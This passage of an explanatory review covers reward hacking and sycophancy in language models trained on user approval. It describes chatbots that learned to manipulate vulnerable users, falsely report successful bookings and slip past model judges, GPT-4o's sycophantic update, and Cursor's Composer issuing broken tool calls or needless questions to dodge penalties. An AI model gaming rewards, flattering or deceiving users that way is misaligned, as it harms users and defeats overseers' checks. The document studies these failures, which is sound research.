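Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. Suppose the language model covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round contributes $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta\log(d/k))$, and the rounds add up to

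$$d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

Retraining adds $\beta d \log k$ compared with a single round. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each extra round adds less than the one before. Retraining doesn't reduce the losses already included in $\alpha$, such as those from ordinary noise. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and that distances add up, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it.

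Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each round, the current 410-million-parameter language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, on those choices and optimised the language model against it.

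Retraining helped substantially. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, with every method the researchers compared for combining the data. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed from round to round. But for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four rounds with every method. Even when the average scores were close, the distributions of proxy and gold scores moved apart again at high divergence.

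Two choices mattered most:

- Training each proxy on the preference data from all rounds worked better than using only the latest data or a sample of fixed size. Averaging the old and new proxies was no substitute when they were small, though it became more competitive with larger ones.
- Restarting the language model from its original version each round was the most reliable option. When the researchers carried on from the latest version instead, the model over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth round, despite the new proxies.

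The second result limits what Gao and colleagues' calculation can predict, because their distances add up only if each round continues from the previous one. The result also means that a better measure may not repair a model that has already over-optimised an earlier measure. Restarting avoids this but loses progress the developer might have wanted to keep.

A repaired measure may also work only for a limited amount of training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used corrected rewards to train new models from scratch in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. The new models did nearly as well as possible, but in the glucose simulation, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

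### When the evaluator shares the author's history

A developer can save more money by replacing human raters with a language model, including when judging whether an update has worked. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can go wrong even when no model's parameters change. For five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 graded a college application essay and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. The study started with 23 essays written by people and hired 23 people as annotators, three of whom graded each version using the same criteria.

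The judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge gave the rewritten versions much higher scores than the humans did. By the last round, the human scores were falling. Both sets of scores kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the humans saw either no improvement after the first rewrite or a decline.

A third copy of GPT-3.5, which graded each essay without being given the earlier rounds, stayed close to the human scores, so the use of a language model as grader does not fully explain the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. That gap was clear when the judge and the author had the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when one had more than the other. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way. The gap was smaller with GPT-4,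 and both models are now old, so the experiment is better evidence about the mechanism than about the size of the effect today. For developers who use one model to check another, it suggests using a judge that isn't given the earlier rounds and comparing its scores with human ones.

### What user gaming adds

In almost all of this work, the source of truth stays fixed. The gold models used by Gao and colleagues and by Wolf and colleagues apply the same standard in every round and have nothing to gain from the outcome. Gao and colleagues state that their experiments don't capture adversarial failure and that their formulas may not hold when it occurs.

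When users game a measure, its error grows with the reward for scoring well. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the variation that gaming adds to a score increases with the weight the developer puts on that score. This can turn ordinary regressional noise into over-optimisation, as an extension of the earlier table shows. Suppose a marketplace promotes the highest-scoring of $n$ sellers, and promotion is worth more when $n$ is larger. Sellers then try harder to game the score as $n$ grows, and the standard deviation of the resulting error rises from 1 to 2, 3 and 4 as $n$ goes from 10 to 100, 1,000 and 10,000. For each $n$, the error is normally distributed and independent of quality.

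| Sellers per promotion | Winner's score | Winner's true quality, fixed error | Winner's true quality, growing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.77 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 10.25 | 2.29 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 15.88 | 2.72 | 0.93 |

With growing error, the winner's score rises faster than before, but true quality peaks and then declines. Bayes' rule no longer gives a lasting correction. From data collected at $n = 100$, the marketplace would estimate that a fifth of a seller's lead is real. If it then promoted one seller in 1,000, it would expect a winner scoring 10.25 to have a quality of 2.05, twice the actual figure. Retraining would correct the fraction to a tenth, but only until the marketplace next changed what it rewards.

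The example still assumes that good and bad sellers game equally. If the worst sellers have the most to gain from fake reviews, the error depends on quality, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that selecting can then be far worse than not selecting at all. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is thicker where quality is lower. As selection gets stricter, the expected quality of the winners falls without limit.

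Users can also change the error without meaning to. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system in which users say what they want next, but their stated preferences drift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure used to choose an algorithm underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure correlated at 0.8 with users' actual satisfaction. But the algorithm that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, achieved an actual satisfaction of only 986, while the best candidate achieved 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence of what happens in practice, but it shows how a test based on fixed assumptions about users can select an algorithm that performs very badly once those users respond to it.

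## Language models trained on user approval

A company that runs a chatbot wants it to help people but can't measure help directly. It can instead reward the chatbot for approval, measured by thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, or whether people come back the next day. People usually approve of answers that solve their problem, but a reply can also win approval without helping, such as by praising weak work or hiding that a task failed.

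The best-known result is sycophancy, a term researchers apply to several kinds of flattery and agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inappropriate agreement, that is, endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction or at least a caveat, so agreeing with a user who is right does not count.

The experiments in the previous section used a fixed standard to judge every answer. Paid annotators come fairly close to a fixed standard, because they follow written guidelines and the model usually knows nothing about them. Users, by contrast, rate advice about their own marriage or business plan, often after telling the model a lot about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes user feedback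 easier to exploit, since the model can adapt to the person rating it. User ratings are also free, so a company could retrain on them continuously.

### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues ran the update loop with language models in place of users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users.
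2. Another language model plays each user and rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers count the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. They train the chatbot to write more replies like the first group and fewer like the second.

The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it needs only separate examples of good and bad answers rather than paired answers to compare. The conversations started from about 128,000 machine-written situations in four settings.

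| Setting | Simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the urge |
| Booking | Wants a ticket and can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim that the booking worked, or discourage the user from booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
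| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In the advice setting, users who took the risk had a good short-term experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Training therefore rewarded whatever persuaded users to take the risk.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. One trained chatbot told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medication from work and selling it was a clever plan. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behaviour, so the result isn't limited to one small model.

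### Why a small minority is enough

In the main tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic for therapy, so they also tested mixed populations, in which most users preferred sound advice and a vulnerable minority preferred encouragement. The chatbot could read notes on each user, which for vulnerable users included hints that they were gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

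A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows why so few are enough. Suppose that encouragement raises a vulnerable user's rating by $g$ and lowers anyone else's by $l$, and that a share $p$ of users are vulnerable. A chatbot that has to treat everyone alike gains from encouragement only if

$$pg > (1-p)\,l.$$

At $p = 0.02$, $g$ must be more than 49 times $l$. But a chatbot that can recognise vulnerable users gains by encouraging them whenever $g$ is positive, whatever $p$ is. A small minority means fewer training examples, but it doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward.

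The clue that identifies a vulnerable user can be arbitrary. In one variant, half the users were vulnerable and the notes differed only in the person's favourite colour. The chatbot learned to exploit users who liked red, and learned faster than it had with the hints about gullibility. The researchers suspect that a word like "gullible" made the safety-trained model more careful at first. In another variant, the opening situations were identical and the chatbot had to find out about users by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% with the others.

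Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change, even in chatbots trained entirely on vulnerable users. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the tests showed no difference from the original model. General test questions seldom contain the clue that triggers the behaviour, so Williams and colleagues recommend checking conversations like those used in training, which normally only the developer can do.

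### Why safety training and model judges fell short

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into every training round. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly, even when these examples made up three quarters of the training data. Scores on the public tests improved, so a developer relying on them would have thought the remedy had worked. The safety examples probably taught the chatbot to handle ordinary harmful requests, while the ratings kept rewarding it for making exceptions for particular users.

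The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini screen out harmful conversations before training. They tried a plain question about harm, a written set of principles, a five-point harm score, and a version that used rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Screening often reduced harm, but no version was consistently best.

Screening failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy and politics, the judge removed most of the seriously harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that passed. In booking and advice, the judge missed subtle steering, even though it had access to information that bookings had failed and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception. With screening in place, the chatbot stopped inventing successful bookings and instead talked users out of booking, for example by asking whether they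 really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Adding a judge changes the training target from user approval alone to approval by both the user and the judge. This is a better proxy, but training still favours replies that satisfy both without helping the user. The New York reply is an example, and a human reviewer could easily overlook the problem too.

Reading the model's written reasoning is not a dependable safeguard either. Williams and colleagues tested a chatbot trained with a user population that was 10% vulnerable. When asked to reason before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Some of this reasoning openly discussed manipulating people, which a monitor could catch, but the researchers caution that such text may not reflect what causes the reply.

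### What simulated users leave open

This experiment shows that the loop can produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it, but not how many real people would reward it. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users approve of harmful replies, and they set the booking tool to fail every time. The simulated users rated every conversation, whereas real users rarely rate anything. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, so no user could later discover that a ticket hadn't been booked and come back to complain.

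Williams and colleagues did not use real people because repeatedly deploying such chatbots would be expensive and possibly unethical. They instead cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF can lead models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

A later experiment at Meta did use real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart emoji (a "Love" reaction). Users gave one to about one message in a thousand. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted Love reactions. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

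| Weight on Love reactions | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The farewells were reward hacking. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

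Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones and sometimes scored justified refusals too low. But it predicted user approval very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained for Love reactions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions. The researchers propose using the model to block releases that would lower approval, alongside separate checks on helpfulness and safety. These checks are essential because a test of approval alone would have favoured the version whose helpfulness fell by 16%.

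In the Meta study, real users' approval diverged from how much the model helped them, even though the reward still included helpfulness and safety. The study isn't a replication of Williams and colleagues' experiment, because it tested the effect of one training run rather than many rounds of deployment and retraining, and it didn't test for manipulation of vulnerable users.

Most of the change was a more cheerful tone. A change in tone may itself make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), tuning models for warmth raised their error rate by about 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and 11 points when the user stated a belief.

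### How strongly people reward flattery

Training on approval would almost inevitably produce flattery if people strongly preferred it, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable the answers were in three datasets of human choices. In a dataset from paid crowdworkers, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes by users of the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries.

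Many of the larger gaps appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user made a correct factual claim. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena votes are closer to thumbs-up ratings, because voters choose answers to their own questions.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, report evidence against a general preference for flattery. Their 1,500 participants discussed decisions with either an ordinary chatbot or one told to be more sycophantic. The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment, both on a five-point scale. The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, giving more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Talking to it still moved people away from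 that leaning on average and made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

The two studies suggest that people like validation only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have tuned their models close to the level users prefer. That level can still be more than is good for users, especially when they are wrong.

Training can also amplify a weak preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy. Claude Opus wrote marking instructions for each value and for its opposite, and the researchers trained a small Llama model on each set. After 10 training steps, models trained on the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than those trained on the opposites. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 2.95 points.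 With 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement relative to their opposites and others reduced it, so the effect depends on how the instructions define good behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about a day.

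OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

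Changes that look harmless separately can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals based on approval give the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Total weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The candid answer still scores higher than the flattering one if the developer adds either of two approval signals alone, each with a weight of 0.2. If the developer adds both, the flattering answer scores higher, even though the primary reward is still higher for the candid answer and carries most of the weight. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

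OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. Offline evaluations raised no concerns, and people liked the new model in a small A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. But the release process included no test for sycophancy. The A/B tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they measured much the same approval that training had rewarded. They could confirm that the update won more approval, but they did not independently check whether it helped people.

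OpenAI writes that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that their main concern was tone and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a clearer warning. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to the model's over-the-top validation, and three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

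### How far the thumbs signal was to blame

OpenAI attributes the failure only partly to the new signal. Its "early assessment" is that several changes may together have contributed, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also says that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts more of the blame on feedback, saying the company had focused too much on short-term reactions. It also says OpenAI already used thumbs ratings in training, whereas the later account calls the thumbs reward an addition. These statements could both be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, but the company doesn't explain the difference. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's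 later account, Willison was surprised that the company seemed to be using the data this way for the first time.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries are firmer about the cause, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. None of these accounts describes retraining the same model without the thumbs reward, which would have measured its effect directly. The reward is a plausible major cause, but how much it contributed remains unknown.

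As far as anyone has reported, most users pressed thumbs-up because they liked an answer, not to game the training. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions people coordinating their ratings or trying to influence the next version.

Whether the episode counts as drift depends on what happened before April. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI restored the March version, which was one of those updates, because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding, so the rollback undid only the latest update. This suggests that the problem grew over at least two updates, although OpenAI published no measurements to confirm it.

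OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B test results looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. In the shorter account, it also promised to give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight when using feedback.

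The last of these promises depends on what OpenAI counts as satisfaction. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people who tried the April version were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. The update might therefore also have scored well on a measure of whether people come back. Commercial pressure to increase use continued after the rollback. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

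### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, directly against sycophancy. According to the model's system card, as quoted in *GPT 5s are alive*, OpenAI scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, and that some users complained it was colder.

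Crude sycophancy has become rare in some recent models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a sycophancy rate of zero in 22 of 24 combinations of model, test and prompting method. The tests were of older kinds, such as pushing back on an answer to see if the model retracts it. The samples were small, and the paper interprets the zeros as a sign that these tests have become too easy.

Harder tests still find large differences between models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to attract unwarranted agreement and sent them to 14 models from 2024 to 2026. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The rate averaged 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when they seemed open to it.

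Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate in every model, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus, 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini and 7.0 on average. A profile of someone else had little effect. The profiles were synthetic and sat directly before the message, so the test was harsher than much ordinary use. But chatbots with memory do collect such information about their users, and the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' study used similar notes to select which users to exploit.

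Social pressure also makes capable models give worse answers. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) scored models' advice on dementia care from 0 to 7 at five levels of pressure. From the lowest level to the highest, GPT-5's score fell from 7.0 to 4.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.2 to 3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 5.4 to 1.6 and Mistral Large's from 6.0 to 0.2. At the highest level, Mistral Large largely supported the proposed intervention without mentioning that it might deceive the patient.

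Comparisons over time don't show a steady decline across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 more models from eight companies. Every model offered more support for the user's leaning than opposition to it, with no significant trend after 2024. This measure picks up mild one-sidedness, which may persist even as blatant flattery disappears. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that average sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0, which was not significantly different from the 2.0 average.

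Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly better than Opus 5 on Anthropic's own automated audit, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). It averaged 1.60, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The published averages don't include margins of error.

Together these results suggest that developers can greatly reduce sycophancy when they train against it and test for it, but that not all of them have done so. A low average can also hide higher rates in particular subjects. An Anthropic analysis quoted by Willison (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People seldom have a correct answer to check against on these subjects, so they are least likely to penalise sycophancy in their ratings.

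## Models that exploit how user behaviour becomes reward

Most users never rate an answer, but every user does something after receiving one, such as keeping or deleting the code, replying or closing the window, or sharing or forgetting the text. Researchers call this behaviour implicit feedback because the developer has to infer from it whether the answer was good.

Software records what the user did, the developer decides which records to use, a rule or classifier labels each record, and a formula turns the labels into a reward. A model in training can exploit a mistake at any of these steps. Users who gave the thumbs ratings used in the GPT-4o update were at least expressing an opinion, but a user who keeps a piece of code may have approved of it or may not have read it.

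Implicit feedback does carry information, but the gains from using it are uneven. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses follow-up messages, such as corrections, by comparing the probability the model assigns to its original answer with and without the user's reply in view. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tried to learn from implicit feedback in two collections of chatbot conversations. Using the content of the feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies two general weaknesses in such data, the lack of definite negatives (silence doesn't mean dislike) and selection bias.

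### Which signals improve a chatbot

An early test used BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) labelled 3.1 million of its messages good or bad according to what the user did next. They trained a separate classifier to predict each kind of label, and used it to pick the most promising of 20 candidate replies. Crowdworkers compared these picks with BlenderBot's ordinary replies, and GPT-3.5 checked them for unwanted behaviour.

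| What counted as a good message | Lead over ordinary replies | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17% | 9% | 32.5% |
| User replied at all | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| User wrote 20 words or more | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 46% |
| User wrote 5 words or more, not negative | +8.5 | 13% | 6% | 60% |
| User wrote 5 words or more, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 49% |

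The lead is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost. Selecting for any reply did not improve quality and produced the most controversial messages, possibly because provocation makes people answer. Selecting for long replies gave the biggest overall improvement but made the chatbot less friendly. An angry user can write 20 words as easily as a happy one. Selecting for joyful replies halved the share of controversial messages, though Pang and colleagues point out that avoiding controversy may also prevent discussion of serious matters. Every signal led to more requests for information.

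The behaviour rates come from only 200 replies per signal, and the leads from 200 comparisons (100 for "user replied at all"), so the smaller differences could be noise. Pang and colleagues never redeployed the chatbot, but they suggest that if it now asked too many questions, feedback from a new deployment could correct this.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trade-offs in Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. Rewarding agreement made simulated users agree 8.6 percentage points more often and show less distress. It also made their messages shorter, so the researchers concluded that users were disclosing less, not feeling better. Rewarding long messages made users show more distress and rumination.

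A weighted mix of 26 signals avoided both problems. In a live test with about 6,700 users per version, a model trained on the mix raised seven-day retention by 2.6 percentage points. Retention is still a proxy for users getting better, and the company chose it partly because symptom surveys were impractical at that scale. Training could also exploit the mix. In simulation, one training method raised predicted retention by 7 points while reducing the chatbot's replies to a repeated filler token.

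### Cursor's real-time training

Cursor makes a code editor with its own AI models. It first trained on user behaviour with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains a simplified version of the reward, which is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns on average

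$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so training favours a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying the two ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) implies that, for the same amount of use, people accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer they didn't want. Acceptance isn't the same as quality, though. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, found that using acceptance as the reward for deciding what to display can lead to worse suggestions.

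Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes on larger jobs, such as reading files, running commands and editing code across a project. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company trains it on users' responses. They argue that a company can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer, so training on real use removes a source of error. Each cycle takes about five hours:

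1. People work with the current version, and Cursor's software records how they respond.
2. Cursor converts billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these interactions into reward signals.
3. It adjusts all of the model's weights in the direction the rewards imply.
4. It runs the new version on its own tests and, if nothing has become significantly worse, releases it.

The short cycle keeps the training data "on-policy", meaning it comes from the version being trained or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would increase the risk of over-optimisation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of Meta's social chatbots, also reports a benefit from recent data. Training on prompts from the latest version's conversations led to 10.6% more engagement per active user than training on prompts from earlier versions.

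In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no baselines, sample sizes or margins of error. Cursor is reporting on its own product, using data that outsiders can't check.

### Broken tool calls

Cursor's model Composer acts by issuing tool calls, such as an instruction to open a file. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, which fail, from the training data. This looks like ordinary data cleaning, but Composer learned to issue an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because the example was then discarded and it avoided a negative reward.

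For illustration, suppose a model receives a reward of $+1$ for success and $-1$ for failure, and has a 20% chance of completing a hard task. An honest attempt then receives an average reward of $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$. A broken call produces no training example, so its reward is effectively 0. Training makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, broken calls become more likely even though training never rewards them directly.

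Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. In the invented case, a broken call would then earn $-1$, so an honest attempt would again be the better option.

The flaw resembles the selective labels problem that lenders face, except that Composer's own behaviour determined which of its failures were excluded from the data. Discarding invalid calls does little damage while those calls are accidental, but it creates a loophole once training can make them more frequent.

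### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes. A bad edit could lower its reward, but a clarifying question contained no code to penalise, so Composer learned to ask questions when an edit was risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to avoid editing never reversed. Jackson and colleagues say that editing rates fall sharply if nobody intervenes. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward to stabilise the rate of editing. It hasn't published either version of the reward formula.

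A simple reward with the same flaw would give $+1$ for an edit the user keeps, $-1$ for one the user removes and 0 for a question. Editing then has a higher expected reward than asking only if the user is more than 50% likely to keep the result. If each question carried a penalty of $c$, the threshold would drop to $(1-c)/2$, which is 30% for $c = 0.4$. Too large a penalty would discourage the questions that users need. Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but this causes no trouble because Tab's users haven't asked for a suggestion, whereas Composer's users have asked for work.

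This behaviour can raise the proportion of edits kept, one of the measures Cursor reports. Suppose users make 100 requests, and would keep 90% of the edits in 60 easy cases and 40% in 40 risky ones. An agent that always edits has 70 of its 100 edits kept, or 70%. An agent that asks a question in every risky case, and never goes on to edit, has 54 of 60 kept, or 90%, but its users have less working code. Elsewhere, Cursor describes a "Keep Rate", the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the codebase after fixed intervals. A measure like this is informative only alongside the number of edits, which Cursor did monitor here.

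Meta's team had the reverse problem. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but give one to the concrete answer that follows. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore scored long answers higher than questions. Whether training produces too many questions or too few depends on how the developer scores a reply that gives the user nothing to judge yet.

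### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time training gives a model more to exploit, since every part of the data pipeline is a possible target. But they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done, so each attempted hack works as a bug report. The researchers add that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it makes the model better by definition.

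Both of Composer's hacks arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted, so the argument depends mostly on the "if". Users' reactions also weren't enough to correct either problem. Someone whose task ended in a broken call had reason to be annoyed, but Cursor's filter removed the example before that annoyance could affect training. Cursor credits its monitoring, not complaints, with catching the excess questions.

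The argument therefore holds only for failures that users notice in time and the company measures. Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, and users may not notice a careless fix in that hour if it hides an error message. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) raises the same concern over a longer period. It cites a study in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 code changes generated by Claude Code, and points out that a high acceptance rate doesn't show whether a project's quality holds up over months. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which is about small models that learn from their users, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result.

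Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. This should help more with faults that are visible in the finished work than with those that appear later.

The contrast with simulation is also weaker than Jackson and colleagues suggest, because developers can find hacks without real users if they look for them. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated training in which the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal. Cursor noticed these behaviours by monitoring the model, and added rewards for better behaviour when needed. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor also used monitoring tools to catch reward hacking on the next model's synthetic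 tasks.

Meta's experience gives the argument more support. A reward model trained on user conversations rated replies from the twelfth of the 15 versions in *CharacterFlywheel* higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. In the A/B test, however, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, so real users exposed a failure that the reward model had missed. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. It also decided that models predicting whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up were too easy to exploit as direct rewards, and uses them only to help select training examples.

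The test exposed a loss of engagement, which Meta was measuring. It would not have flagged a change that raised engagement at users' expense. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), about a video recommender, has the same limitation. It argues that real user signals reduce reward hacking because they directly reflect preferences, and reports that training on them raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for a reward model. But those signals were based on viewing duration, so the result shows that training on viewing time increases viewing time, not whether viewers were better off.

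### When selection becomes the reward

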